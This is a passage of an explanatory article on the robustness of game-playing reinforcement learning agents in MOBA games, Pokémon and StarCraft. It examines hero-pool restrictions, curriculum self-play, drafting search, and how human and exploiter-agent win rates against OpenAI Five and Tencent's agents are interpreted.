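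In 2026, Angliss and colleagues made the test more uniform by giving every exploiter the same team, one that all the agents had trained on. Nearly all the exploiters still won about 100% of their games. The agent trained on only that team did noticeably better against an exploiter trained from scratch, but it lost almost every game to one that had first learned by imitating people.

The broader agents had trained with this team, though much less often than the specialist had, so these losses can't be due to an unfamiliar team. Training on more teams can therefore make an agent easier to exploit on a team it already knows, even if it prepares the agent better for new ones.

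Even an opponent that doesn't adapt can expose a weakness like this. One of the three one-team agents that beat each other in a circle lost all 100 games to the simple hand-written bot. The agent it had beaten won 60–40 against the same bot, with the same team. Testing the first agent only against the second would have made it look quite strong.

Angliss and colleagues asked human testers to look for ways to exploit the agent, and strong players adapted to it after several games. These matches also used a single team on both sides, so they provide no evidence about new teams.

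Even the agent's five straight wins against the intermediate player are compatible with a true win rate as low as 55%, and Angliss and colleagues call these matches anecdotal. The two versions of the study report the same scores for agents trained by different methods (fictitious play in 2025, self-play in 2026), so it's unclear which agent the testers faced.

Yu's agent didn't win less often as a best-of-three set went on. This is mildly encouraging, but three games give people little time to adapt. Yu also compared two search methods that used the same network, only one of which approximates an equilibrium, a mix of moves that limits what any opponent can gain. The two methods were almost equal head to head, with one winning 51.7% of 2,048 games.

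Yu then tested both versions against an opponent that could see the agent's move probabilities and hidden choices. This opponent won 83.6% of its games against the version without the equilibrium calculation and 49.6% against the version with it. The 2,048 direct games had not shown this difference. The opponent used only a limited search for the best reply, so a stronger one might still find weaknesses in the better version.

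### Random armies in StarCraft

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of cooperative games, several agents each control one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in AI. Each scenario uses the same units in the same starting positions, so training and testing on the same scenario doesn't measure how well agents perform with other teams.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much agents could achieve in SMAC by memorising what to do. They trained agents that knew only the time and which unit they controlled, not where the enemies were or whether the enemies were still alive. In several scenarios these agents did as well as agents with normal vision, and they failed to learn a good policy in only four of the 14. A high win rate with a fixed team may therefore mean only that an agent has found a sequence of actions that works.

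SMACv2, the revised benchmark, draws new units and starting positions for every battle, and the blind agents failed on all of its maps. Agents with normal vision did reasonably well when both armies had the same units, but they seldom won when the enemy had more, especially with 20 units against 23. Those win rates are low partly because the agents were outnumbered, which would make any player win less often.

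In *SMACv2*, Ellis and colleagues use the same unit probabilities in training and testing. The test therefore resembles random drafting from the training pool, and the result estimates W_p. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless describes the benchmark as a shift in distribution between training and testing, which goes further than *SMACv2*'s own description of evaluation on "previously unseen settings".

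Few of the armies in test battles would be new to the agents. In one of the five-unit scenarios, each unit has a 45% chance of being a Marine, a 45% chance of being a Marauder and a 10% chance of being a Medivac. Five units of three types can form only 21 different armies. Ellis and colleagues trained their agents for 10 million steps. If a battle lasted 200 steps, that would be 50,000 battles, and every army except one made up entirely of Medivacs would appear at least 11 times on average. Test battles therefore differ from training battles mostly in where the units start.

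Another cooperative study, LeRoy and Kolb's *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), changed the teammates' behaviour but kept the types of unit the same. The game had two roles, observers and drones. Some agents trained with a rotating set of partners that had learned by different algorithms, and others trained without that variety. Both groups coped about equally well with unfamiliar partners. This fits OpenAI's experience with human teammates, but it isn't evidence that an agent can handle a new combination of units.

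### Whose team changed?

The experiments differ in whose team changed and in who played the other side:

| Test | Agent's own heroes or team | Other side's heroes or team | Opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues, first test | Familiar | New | Hand-written bot |
| Wei and colleagues, second test | New | Familiar | Hand-written bot |
| Angliss and colleagues, shared team | Familiar | Familiar | Another trained agent |
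| Angliss and colleagues, held-out teams | New to self-play | New to self-play | Another trained agent |
| Ellis and colleagues | Random, mostly familiar | Random, mostly familiar | The game's built-in AI |
| Yu, ladder | Mostly or entirely familiar | Chosen by people | People |

Only Wei and colleagues changed one side at a time, so their design tells us the most about what an agent has failed to learn. Its limitation is that the matchups came from a computer's list of heroes. Yu's opponents chose their own teams, but most met the agent on an anonymous ladder and didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to pick teams that exploit one.

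The experiments also don't vary how individual heroes are combined into teams, which is what makes MOBA lineups so numerous. One-on-one matches have no allies, and the Pokémon teams are swapped as whole units of six. OpenAI's comparison of hero pools used five-hero teams, but it tested only heroes that every agent had practised. To separate unfamiliar heroes from unfamiliar combinations, someone could train an agent on a pool of 40 heroes while preventing certain pairs, such as MingShiyin and HouYi, from appearing on the same team. Testing the agent on those pairs would show how well it combines heroes it already knows, and comparing it with a specialist trained on the pairs would show how much better it could have done.

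## How can an agent be trained to play a large hero pool?

Tencent's researchers trained an agent to play 40 Honor of Kings heroes by postponing random drafting. They first trained several agents on a few fixed lineups, then trained one network to imitate them all, and only then drew lineups at random. They published the method in 2020 as curriculum self-play learning, where a curriculum is an ordering of training tasks from easy to hard. The agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams that chose their own heroes from the pool. Instead of random lineups, developers could also use, for example, the lineups people pick or those the agent plays worst, but the evidence for these alternatives comes mostly from simpler games.

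### Four fixed matchups

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* divides training into three phases, each ending when the agent's Elo rating levels off. Elo ratings are calculated from game results, and the gap between two players' ratings gives the expected win rate between them.

Phase 1 uses only the four fixed matchups, which together include all 40 heroes. Tencent's researchers used records of human games to choose matchups in which each team won about half the time. They say balanced teams make self-play more effective in practice, probably because the agent learns little from one-sided games.

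A separate network, called a teacher, learned each matchup by self-play. Each teacher had 9 million parameters, about half the final network's 17 million. It trained for about 72 hours on half of Tencent's standard allotment of 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs, so two teachers could train at the same time.

In the four matchups, a hero always has the same four teammates and the same five opponents. The agent can learn to play Luna well in one lineup before it has to learn how her role changes in others. Each hero gets the same amount of practice as in random drafts from 40 heroes, since it appears in a quarter of all games either way if the four matchups come up equally often.

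### From four teachers to one student

In phase 2, a single network, the student, learns to imitate all the teachers by distillation, which Wei and colleagues later used for one-against-one matchups. Tencent's student plays games with each teacher's fixed lineup. At every step, the teacher receives the same information as the student and supplies its own action probabilities and its own predictions of future reward. Training adjusts the student to make this loss as small as possible:

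L(θ) = Σᵢ E[ Σₜ ( H(πᵢ(sₜ), π_θ(sₜ)) + Σₖ (Vᵢᵏ(sₜ) − V_θᵏ(sₜ))² ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- θ stands for the student's parameters, and i runs over the teachers.
- sₜ is the situation at step t, and E is the average over games that the student plays.
- πᵢ and π_θ are the action probabilities of teacher i and the student.
- H(p, q) = −Σₐ p(a) log q(a) is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q equal the teacher's probabilities p.
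- Vᵢᵏ and V_θᵏ are their predictions of future reward of type k. There are five types, for gathering resources, kills and deaths, damage, attacking buildings, and winning.

Suppose the teacher attacks with probability 80% and retreats with probability 20%. A student that does each half the time has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Copying the teacher's probabilities exactly lowers it to 0.50, while reversing them raises it to 1.33. The squared term similarly penalizes differences between the student's predictions and the teacher's, so the student also learns how good each situation is.

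It matters that the student plays these games itself, because if the teacher played them, the student would see only the situations that good play leads to. When the student plays, it sometimes walks into danger, and it can then learn from the teacher's output how to get out.

In Tencent's experiments, the student's rating rose quickly and levelled off slightly below the teachers' after about two days, with either 20 or 40 heroes. The student could play every hero, but each in only one lineup. Forty heroes form 780 possible pairs of teammates, and the four fixed matchups include only 80 of them.

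In phase 3, the student returns to self-play, with lineups drawn at random from the whole pool. This is ordinary random drafting with a better starting point, so it still trains the agent for the average win rate over random lineups, W_p, and does not favour the lineups that people choose. Records of human games affect the curriculum only through the choice of the four matchups.

### Does the curriculum beat random drafting from the start?

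Tencent's researchers compared the curriculum with an agent that trained on random lineups from the beginning, using the same hardware:

| Heroes | Method | Fixed lineups | Distillation | Random lineups | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Random from the start | – | – | 192 hours | 192 hours |
| 20 | Curriculum | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 144 hours |
| 40 | Random from the start | – | – | Over 480 hours | No convergence after 480 hours |
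| 40 | Curriculum | 144 hours | 48 hours | 144 hours | 336 hours |

With 20 heroes, the curriculum cut training time by a quarter. With 40, the agent trained with the curriculum converged in two weeks, while the agent trained only on random lineups had not converged after almost three and was still 400 Elo points below the target. On the usual Elo scale, a player 400 points behind wins about one game in 11.

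The baseline was Tencent's own version of random drafting. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls it OpenAI's method, but Tencent ran it on a different game with its own network and hardware, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI Five would have failed with 40 heroes. OpenAI's attempt with 25 heroes also progressed slowly, and its more promising experiment with 80 heroes covered only early training.

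Tencent's researchers tested the agents on only one lineup of ten heroes, which they kept different from the teachers' lineups to make the comparison fair. The target was the rating of an agent that had trained with only those ten heroes and had quickly reached professional level. All ten belonged to both the 20-hero and the 40-hero pool, so the ratings measure how well an agent plays a new combination of familiar heroes. They don't show how well the 40-hero agent played the other 30.

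It's also unclear which part of the curriculum helped. The curriculum combined balanced teams, smaller networks at the start, fixed lineups and distillation, and the published ablation compares the whole curriculum with no curriculum. A simpler scheme, such as adding a few heroes at a time to a pool of random lineups, might have worked nearly as well.

Going from 20 heroes to 40 affected each training phase differently. Distillation took 48 hours with either pool. The fixed-lineup phase took twice as long because there were twice as many teachers. The random phase took six times as long, so it is the phase most likely to become a problem with still more heroes. Even so, that increase is small compared with the growth in possible lineups, which rose about 4,600-fold, from 47 million to 214 billion. The agent must therefore have carried over most of what it learned from one lineup to another.

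For 100 heroes, the same method would need ten teachers, and phase 1 would take about 360 hours on the same hardware. How long phase 3 would take is unknown.

### Drafting from a pool too large to search completely

An agent that can play 40 heroes also needs a way to choose among them. OpenAI's minimax program could rate every finished lineup in advance and work backwards to find the best pick at each step. If a computer rated a million lineups a second, this would take about five seconds for 17 heroes, two and a half days for 40, and 170 years for the 102 heroes in Chen and colleagues' version of Honor of Kings. Chen and colleagues say that pruning, which skips sequences of picks that can't affect the answer, doesn't help enough.

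Tencent's researchers used Monte Carlo tree search instead, which explores only the promising parts of the tree of possible drafts. It repeats four steps thousands of times before each pick:

1. Starting from the current draft, follow promising picks until reaching a draft that the search hasn't explored.
2. Add the possible next picks to the tree.
3. Estimate how good the new draft is for each side.
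4. Update the average value of every draft along the path.

The search has to divide its time between picks that look good and picks it has hardly tried. In JueWuDraft, a later version of the drafting program, Chen and colleagues choose the hero h with the highest value of

Q(h) + c × P(h) × √N / n(h).

Here Q(h) is the average result so far of picking h, n(h) is the number of times the search has tried h, and N is the total number of tries across all heroes. P(h) is a neural network's initial estimate of how promising h is, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks each time the search tries h, so the search may return to a hero with a poor average if it has seldom tried that hero. The full formula has one more term, which stops parallel searches from all following the same path.

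Step 3 needs an estimate because a finished draft has no winner. For the 40-hero agent, Tencent's researchers trained a small network on 30 million self-play games to predict a lineup's win rate from its ten heroes. They then trained a second network on 10 million simulated drafts, each scored by the win-rate predictor, to estimate the value of unfinished drafts so that the search doesn't have to play out the rest of the draft every time.

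Over 1,000 matches per comparison, the tree search had a mean win rate of 0.86 against random picks and 0.68 against a rule that always took the remaining hero with the highest individual win rate. That rule ignores teammates and opponents, so the second result suggests that combinations of heroes matter a good deal, at least when the agent plays them.

### The predictor learns the agent's own weaknesses

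Because the win-rate predictor learns from self-play, it can undervalue a hero that the agent plays badly, as OpenAI's program probably did with Earthshaker.

Chen and colleagues give some idea of how large the errors could be. They trained one predictor on 30 million self-play games and another on 30 million games between people in the top 5% of players, with the same 95 heroes in both sets. Heroes' average win rates ranged from 41.4% to 55.4% in the human games and from 26.4% to 81.9% in self-play.

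They suggest that self-play exaggerates the differences between heroes because similar policies control both sides, whereas differences between human players hide some of the effect of the lineup. But the agent may also have mastered some heroes and not others. The range of human win rates probably understates the differences in hero strength, because people tend to play heroes they know and to pick them when they fit the team. So the comparison doesn't show how many of the heroes with low win rates in self-play are actually weak.

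The predicted benefit of a drafting program depends heavily on the choice of data. JueWuDraft's predicted win rate against random picks was 98.3% with the self-play predictor and 75.6% with the human predictor. Against DraftArtist, an earlier tree-search program without the trained policy and value networks, its predicted win rates were only slightly above even, at 54.8% and 52.5% respectively.

These are all predictions, because Chen and colleagues ran the drafts but not the games. They scored each lineup with the same predictor that JueWuDraft had used to choose it. This tends to inflate a drafting program's scores, because a search for highly rated lineups tends to find those that the predictor overrates.

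JueWuDraft also leaves out bans, but it accounts for series in which a team can use each hero only once by adding up predicted results across the current and later games. This made it hold back some strong heroes for later games, but the predicted benefit was modest. Against an otherwise identical program that considered only the current game, it scored 51.6% in three-game series and 52.8% in five-game series.

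### Tencent's matches against people

Tencent's researchers first tested a 20-hero version, which won all 30 of its matches against professional teams. The 40-hero version then played professional teams every week from 13 February to 30 April 2020 and won 40 of 42 matches. The professionals drafted from the same 40 heroes, and the researchers encouraged them to use the heroes they played best and try different strategies. There were no special restrictions on items or abilities during the matches.

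From 1 to 5 May, Tencent let top-ranked players face the agent in the public version of the game. They could play it as often as they liked, and anyone who beat it got an honorary title and in-game rewards. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7%.

The agent averaged 80.5 actions a minute, compared with 80.3 for top players, so it didn't win by clicking faster. It took 193 milliseconds to respond. Human teams usually open by sending particular types of hero to each of the three lanes, but the agent seldom did. A professional coach called its way of dividing resources "a bit weird but effective" and said that his team had gained slightly more gold and experience at some stages after copying parts of it.

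These matches involved far more lineups than OpenAI Five's, and people chose half of the heroes. But the pool left out about 60 of the game's 101 heroes, so nobody could pick a hero the agent had never played.

### Other ways to choose training lineups

Random drafting gives every lineup in the pool the same chance. A developer who cares more about some lineups than others can change that in several ways:

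| Training lineups | What the agent learns to do well | What it may neglect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Play an average lineup from the pool | The lineups people prefer |
| Drawn with human pick frequencies | Play the drafts people use now | Unpopular heroes and later patches |
| Taken from human games, for imitation | Act as people did | Lineups missing from the records, and moves better than people's |
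| Weighted towards badly played ones | Improve where it falls furthest short | Ordinary lineups, if the weights are too strong |
| Chosen by an adversary | Limit its worst results | Its average result, and lineups the adversary overlooks |

**Human pick frequencies.** A developer that runs the game can easily get the data for this scheme. Chen and colleagues' 30 million human games came from just ten days in August 2020. That is too few games to estimate the frequency of each lineup, because 95 heroes allow about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ lineups, but it is plenty for smaller combinations. An average pair of teammates would appear in more than 130,000 of the games.

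A developer could therefore fit a model of how people draft and use it to generate training lineups. Chen and colleagues describe a program by Summerville and others that predicts the next pick from the earlier ones. They object that it finds "what is likely to be picked, not what is necessarily best". Predicting likely picks is a drawback in a program that has to draft well, but it is what a developer needs to imitate human drafts.

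Yu's Pokémon agent trained on human-built teams and won more than half of its ladder sets. Yu didn't compare it with an agent trained on random teams, so we don't know how much using human-built teams helped. An agent that trained only on current human drafts would have little practice with a hero that became popular after the next patch.

An agent can be trained to imitate human games, copying how people play their heroes as well as which lineups they choose. An earlier Tencent paper, *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games*, used imitation alone. That method would miss strategies like the agent's unusual division of resources, because a program that copies people isn't trained to find strategies they don't use.

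The heroes an agent can learn from recorded human play depend entirely on the recordings. *MOBA-VL* (2026) describes an agent for Honor of Kings that learns from screenshots and mouse actions, recorded 20 times a second. The data cover about 1,000 minutes of human play, and the recorded player always uses the hero Daji. Another thousand minutes of Daji would add variety in teammates and opponents but no examples of how to control another hero.

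Many developers combine imitation with self-play, as Angliss and colleagues did for Pokémon. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Honor of Kings agents trained to help a human teammate, represented in training by a model of human play. Training only in these mixed teams somewhat weakened the agents' ability to win, so Gao and colleagues kept a share of ordinary self-play games, in which agents controlled the whole team. They varied the teammates rather than the heroes, but training only on human drafts could similarly weaken agents on other lineups.

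A developer can give the agent more practice with the lineups it plays worst. Suppose half of the training games use lineups drawn at random from the whole pool, and the other half use lineups drawn from the 1% that the agent plays worst. Each lineup in that 1% then comes up about 50 times as often as it would if every game were drawn at random. The rest come up half as often, so the agent still sees every kind of lineup.

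The 1% is hard to find. A low win rate may only mean that the heroes are weak, and self-play can hide bad play. If copies of the agent misplay both teams equally badly, each team may still win 50% of its games.

Tencent's teachers could serve as specialists for estimating the learning shortfall, but there were only four. Training a thousand specialists, two at a time for 72 hours each, would take about four years on the same hardware and would still cover a tiny fraction of the 214 billion lineups. A developer would have to train specialists on a small sample and guess which other lineups have the same problems.

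A drafting program is close to being an adversary that picks lineups, because it searches for teams that beat the other side. If both copies of the agent used tree search to draft their training games, they would practise with and against well-chosen teams instead of random ones.

This could make the agent's blind spots permanent. A hero who wins 26% of self-play games would almost never appear in such drafts, so the agent would get little practice that might show the hero's real strength. People who play that hero well could then pick it against an agent that has hardly ever faced it. Including some random lineups in training would prevent this, because every hero would keep appearing.

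An adversary that searches for the largest shortfall would favor such a hero. This approach mostly beat random sampling in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, but in a MOBA it would need specialists to find the shortfall.

### Full hero pools in 2026

An agent can be trained to play a complete hero roster. Tencent's researchers wrote in 2020 that they were already training one on all 101 heroes, and Chen and colleagues' self-play games from the same year used 95. By 2024, Gao and colleagues were running all their Honor of Kings experiments in the normal five-against-five mode with the full pool of more than 100 heroes. However, *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, published in 2025, still gives the size of Tencent's pool as 40 heroes.

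In Gao and colleagues' tests with people, each team had one person and four agents, and played against a fixed opponent team. The 30 participants were experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. The study measured how well the agents helped their human teammates achieve their own goals, such as collecting more resources or having more highlight moments. Because it wasn't a contest between people and agents, it doesn't show how often five such agents would beat a professional team that could draft any hero.

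Some recent research still uses very small pools. *Pareto-guided Pipeline for Distilling Featherweight AI Agents in Mobile MOBA Games* (2026) tests Honor of Kings agents on eight teams, formed by choosing one of two heroes for each of three positions. This reduces the bias of testing on a single favourable team, which is the paper's stated reason for doing it. But all eight teams come from the same six heroes, so good results are weak evidence of how well the agents would play the rest of the roster.

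It is less clear whether a full-pool agent has played professionals under unrestricted drafting. Tencent's 42 professional matches in 2020 used 40 heroes, and Gao and colleagues' full-pool tests did not include professional opponents.

A proposed match in League of Legends could be a much harder test. The game had 171 characters in November 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), enough for about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ lineups, some five million times as many as Tencent's pool of 40 allows. That month, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, should play the best human team in 2026. Sheep Esports reports that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted, and that a co-founder of Riot Games, which develops the game, offered to discuss it. There seems to be no report that the match had taken place by early December 2026.

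VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* reports that Musk would require Grok to watch the monitor through a camera, without data from the game itself, and to react and click no faster than a person. These conditions don't specify which characters the teams could pick. If the organisers allowed only a small pool, a win for Grok wouldn't show whether it could win with full drafts.

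On 1 December 2026, Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX streamed a system called Groktimus playing Diablo IV with people in real time for three hours (Imperatrice, 2026, *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*). It worked from images of the game and used keyboard and mouse controls, which are some of the skills a League of Legends match would require. Diablo IV is an action role-playing game without a competitive draft, so the system didn't have to face a team that opponents had picked to beat it.

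## What do win rates against humans show about robustness?

OpenAI Five won two games against the world champions, OG, in April 2019, but Berner and colleagues acknowledge that one such match doesn't prove that the agent broadly understands everything human players might try. Five days later, OpenAI opened the agent to the public in OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one agent and wanted to find out whether they could also beat the five-player one.

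Arena ran for 78 hours, from 18 to 21 April. In its competitive mode, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and the agent won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. The agent was much stronger than nearly everyone who played it, but this win rate doesn't show how much the draft helped, or how the agent would have done with lineups that people didn't pick.

### The abandoned games

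In 3,140 of the agent's 7,215 wins, the human team abandoned the game. Berner and colleagues count these as wins because the agent never quits. They write that people often left when they were losing, and sometimes right after a bad draft, before play began. A few probably left for technical or personal reasons.

Excluding abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs those 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, which includes abandoned games.

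The win rate barely changes, but the loss rate nearly doubles, from 0.58% to 1.02%. Neither win rate measures only how well the agent plays. The higher win rate includes games that the agent won through the draft alone, while the lower one leaves out many games that it was winning and the drafts that people considered hopeless. If everyone had stayed and people had won 2% of the abandoned games, the agent would have lost 105 games instead of 42, and its win rate would have been 98.6%.

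Completed games also include a draft advantage, because OpenAI's program chose the agent's heroes. Its effect can be roughly estimated by assuming that a better draft multiplies the odds of winning, as a rating advantage does in the Elo system. In completed games the agent won 97 times for every loss. In the first game against OG, the program put the agent's chance of winning at 67.6% after the draft, or odds of about 2.1 to 1. If the average Arena draft was that favourable, the agent's odds with an even lineup would be about 46 to 1, a win rate of 98%.

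By the program's estimate, the first draft at the 2018 Benchmark was much more one-sided, giving it a 95% chance of winning, or odds of 19 to 1. If Arena drafts were like that, the agent would win only about 84% of games with even lineups. That figure is probably too low, since human observers saw no such gap between the teams, but the Arena totals fit either case.

### What a small sample leaves open

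A win rate from a few games could easily be far from the true one. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. For two wins out of two, the lower end is the win rate p at which two straight wins would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving p² = 0.025 gives p = 0.16, so the result against OG is compatible with any true win rate from 16% to 100%. Here are the intervals for some of the agent's other results:

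| Games | Record | 95% interval for the win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OG, April 2019 | 2–0 | 16% to 100% |
| Major games since October 2018 in which the agent didn't draft its own heroes | 6–0 | 54% to 100% |
| All major games since October 2018 | 12–0 | 74% to 100% |
| Arena, completed games | 4,075–42 | 98.6% to 99.3% |
| Arena, all games | 7,215–42 | 99.2% to 99.6% |

The Arena intervals are narrow, but they were calculated as if the games were independent and equally hard to win. They weren't, because many teams played more than once and one team accounted for ten of the 42 losses. The intervals also apply only to similar groups of players who pick similar heroes.

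The 7,257 games can have included at most 0.15% of the 4.9 million lineups that 17 heroes allow. Suppose that some hard class of lineups came up in 1% of the games, or about 73. Even if the agent won all 73, its true loss rate on those lineups could still be about 4%, seven times its overall loss rate. An agent with a 4% loss rate would win all 73 games about 5% of the time (0.96⁷³ ≈ 0.05).

The agent may not have won all 73 games with hard lineups. All 42 losses could have come from that 1% of games, which would mean it lost 58% of them and won every other game. Its overall win rate would still be 99.4%. Arena also provides no direct evidence about lineups that nobody picked.

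### Were people playing their usual game?

Human players also face a distribution shift when they play an agent with a small hero pool. Professionals learn to draft and play with more than a hundred heroes. In a Reddit discussion of the OG match, the commenter atlatic argued that professionals would need to practise the 17-hero game to understand it, and that they had little reason to do so when tournaments pay them to practise the full game. The commenter thought that OG hadn't taken the match seriously and suggested that a prize of about $1 million might make professionals do so.

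The agent, however, had trained for months under almost exactly these rules. OpenAI's Filip Wolski said the settings were practically identical to those at The International in 2018, according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros*. Before the match, Irpan had thought OG's only chance was a radical change to the restrictions. A sudden change would have made the game unfamiliar to both sides, and people can adapt within a few games while a frozen agent can't.

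The choice of heroes may also have helped the agent. Another commenter in the same discussion said the usual counter to five heroes attacking together is split-pushing, in which fast-moving heroes go around the main group and attack buildings it has left undefended. The commenter said the 17-hero pool had no heroes who make this possible. If so, OpenAI had removed one of the best counters to the agent's usual style.

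But a restricted pool can also favour people. OpenAI left out heroes who control several units at once, and banned items that let other heroes do so, such as Manta Style and Helm of the Dominator. A trained agent might use these much better than a person with a single mouse can. OG also knew each of the 17 heroes, even if they weren't used to drafting from such a short list. We can't tell whether the restrictions helped the humans or the AI more without testing both sides with a bigger pool.

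Some earlier restrictions were more obviously unfair to professionals. When OpenAI announced the agent in June 2018, its games had no Roshan and no wards (items that reveal part of the map). Irpan (2018) thought it "ridiculous" to ask a professional team to play without them. OpenAI had lifted both restrictions by August.

Irpan objected to the restricted hero pool in 2019 because people can't learn anything from the agent about heroes it doesn't play, and because its strategies may not carry over to the full game. The same reasoning applies to robustness, since a strategy may look safe only because nobody is allowed to pick the hero who counters it.

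OG's Johan Sundstein, known as N0tail, thought his team would have won with more practice against the agent. In an interview that Irpan quotes, he said OG would surely win at least one game out of five, and would be winning "very very reliably" if they could play fifty. He thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning what each team can see of the map. He had an obvious reason to say this after losing, and he admitted to The Register that the second game had been "rough", but two games were too few to show whether he was right.

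### The search for exploits

Arena partly addresses the objection that people hadn't had enough practice. They could play repeatedly during the event, and one person spent nearly 30 hours on it, according to GamesBeat. The agent also didn't learn from these games, so a trick that worked once would probably work again. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that teams repeated whatever had been most successful. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord.

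Irpan had predicted that somebody would find a "cheese" strategy, a trick that the agent couldn't handle. Visitors to a tournament had found several when OpenAI let them play the one-on-one agent. With so many people trying, Irpan expected the number of attempts to matter more than the players' skill.

The first human win took 459 games and just over six hours. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and mentions allegations of cheating on the human side. Only three teams won in the agent's first 1,000 games. If each won once, the agent lost 0.3% of those games and 0.6% of the rest. People may have been getting better at beating it, but chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about 15% of the time.

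Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that works against hand-written bots. The win rates support his claim, because players would have shared an easy exploit and the agent would have started losing much more often.

There was a harder one, though. One team won ten games in a row. Even a team with a 50% chance in each game would manage this only once in about 1,000 attempts, so it can't have been luck against an agent that usually wins 99.4% of the time. ONE Esports describes what the team did:

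- It split-pushed and avoided fights with the agent's heroes.
- It killed the agent's creeps, the weak computer-controlled creatures, before they reached its base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the agent couldn't break in.
- It used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and then get away.
- It bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and used them to destroy the agent's main structure before the agent reacted.

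The strategy is mostly a way of playing rather than a choice of heroes, so it isn't covariate shift. ONE Esports doesn't list the team's heroes, so the draft may have helped too. The team also split-pushed with a pool that supposedly had no good heroes for it. The strategy might be stronger with the full roster, although an agent trained on those heroes would probably have encountered it more often in self-play.

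Brockman wrote that the agent's hand-written scripts were a clear weakness that more training wouldn't fix, but that the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility. Scripts decided when to buy wards, and one of nadipity's colleagues on the OpenAI team listed ward placement among the skills that were unexpectedly hard for the agent to learn. So N0tail's view about vision, formed after only two games, seems to have been right.

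Very few other teams won repeatedly. GamesBeat counts four that won two games in a row and three that won three, while WIN.gg counts two with streaks of three or more. GamesBeat also reports that the teams with at least one win had a combined win rate of 24%. Since they won 42 games, they must have played about 175. The other 3,164 teams lost all their roughly 7,100 games.

The 24% somewhat overstates how good the winning teams were, because it leaves out equally good teams that happened to lose every game. Even so, a small group of players had a real chance of beating the agent. These players were very strong, with an average rating of about 6,500 MMR, while the 95th percentile of all players was about 5,000. Irpan was right that somebody would find an exploit, but the players' skill clearly mattered as well as the number of attempts.

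The average Arena team played only 2.3 games, so the 99.4% win rate mostly reflects people's first few attempts. Few teams can have played anywhere near the fifty games that N0tail wanted.

### Four claims about strength

When developers say that an agent is strong against people, they could mean several things about lineups. Each needs a different test:

| Claim | Test it needs | Closest evidence for OpenAI Five |
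| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong on average over random lineups | A computer draws both teams from the pool, and people play against the agent | Self-play games |
| Strong on lineups that people choose | People draft both teams to win, without trying to exploit the agent | Arena, where people drafted only their own team |
| Strong with heroes outside the pool | Games that include heroes the agent never trained with | Anecdotes from the developers |
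| Strong against an adversary who picks the lineup | Someone picks all ten heroes to make the agent lose | A loss with the audience's lineup in 2018 and a win in a reverse draft in 2019 |

The claim about random lineups is by far the easiest to test. If the agent wins about 90% of 1,000 games with randomly drawn lineups, that win rate is accurate to about two percentage points. This holds whether the pool allows five million lineups or five quadrillion, just as an opinion poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. A sample covering only 0.15% of lineups can therefore still give a good estimate of the average, as long as the computer chooses the lineups at random.

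Rare failures are a serious problem for the claim that an agent is robust against an adversary. If one lineup in a million is disastrous for the agent, random testing will take about a million games to reach it once, and a single loss wouldn't be enough to identify the lineup as disastrous.

If the agent wins at least 90% of its games on every lineup in the pool, even those an adversary would pick, it must average at least 90% however people draft from that pool, provided that the opponents stay the same. But an agent can average 90% and still do much worse on some lineups.

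An AI's strength on lineups that people choose can be interpreted only if we know who those people are. Tencent's public matches in 2020 are good evidence about the lineups players chose from 40 heroes at the time, but not about later versions of the game.

### How to report a win rate

A useful report of a win rate would start with the hero pool, the draft rules and who drafted. For Arena, this could fit in one sentence: OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games in which people drafted from a pool of 17 heroes against its drafting program, and 3,140 of those wins were games that people abandoned.

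The bans in Arena had no effect, because none of the banned heroes was in the pool. In the Reddit session with nadipity's team, a player worked out that the initials of the banned heroes spelled "OPENAI" (Omniknight, Phoenix, Ember Spirit, Naga Siren, Ancient Apparition and Invoker). In professional play, bans matter a great deal, because they can remove the heroes that an opponent plays best.

Developers should also publish a row of data for every game, listing the ten heroes, each team's side of the map, the result, whether and when anyone abandoned the game, and how often the human team had played before. OpenAI's Jonathan Raiman said during Arena that the team planned to publish results by hero and release replay files. Berner and colleagues report only totals for Arena.

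Even 7,257 games are too few to estimate a win rate for each lineup, but they are enough for smaller combinations, such as pairs of heroes. A pool of 17 heroes contains 136 pairs. If people had picked heroes evenly, each pair would have been on the human team in about 530 games, and the agent would have lost about three of those. By chance alone, one or two pairs would have appeared in eight or more of the agent's 42 losses. Such a pair would therefore need testing in new games before it could be called a weakness.

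With game-by-game data, other researchers could use importance weighting to estimate how the agent would perform under other drafting patterns, such as those in tournaments. This would hardly work for OpenAI Five, because nearly every professional draft includes a hero outside its pool. The method is more useful for an agent that plays most of the roster.

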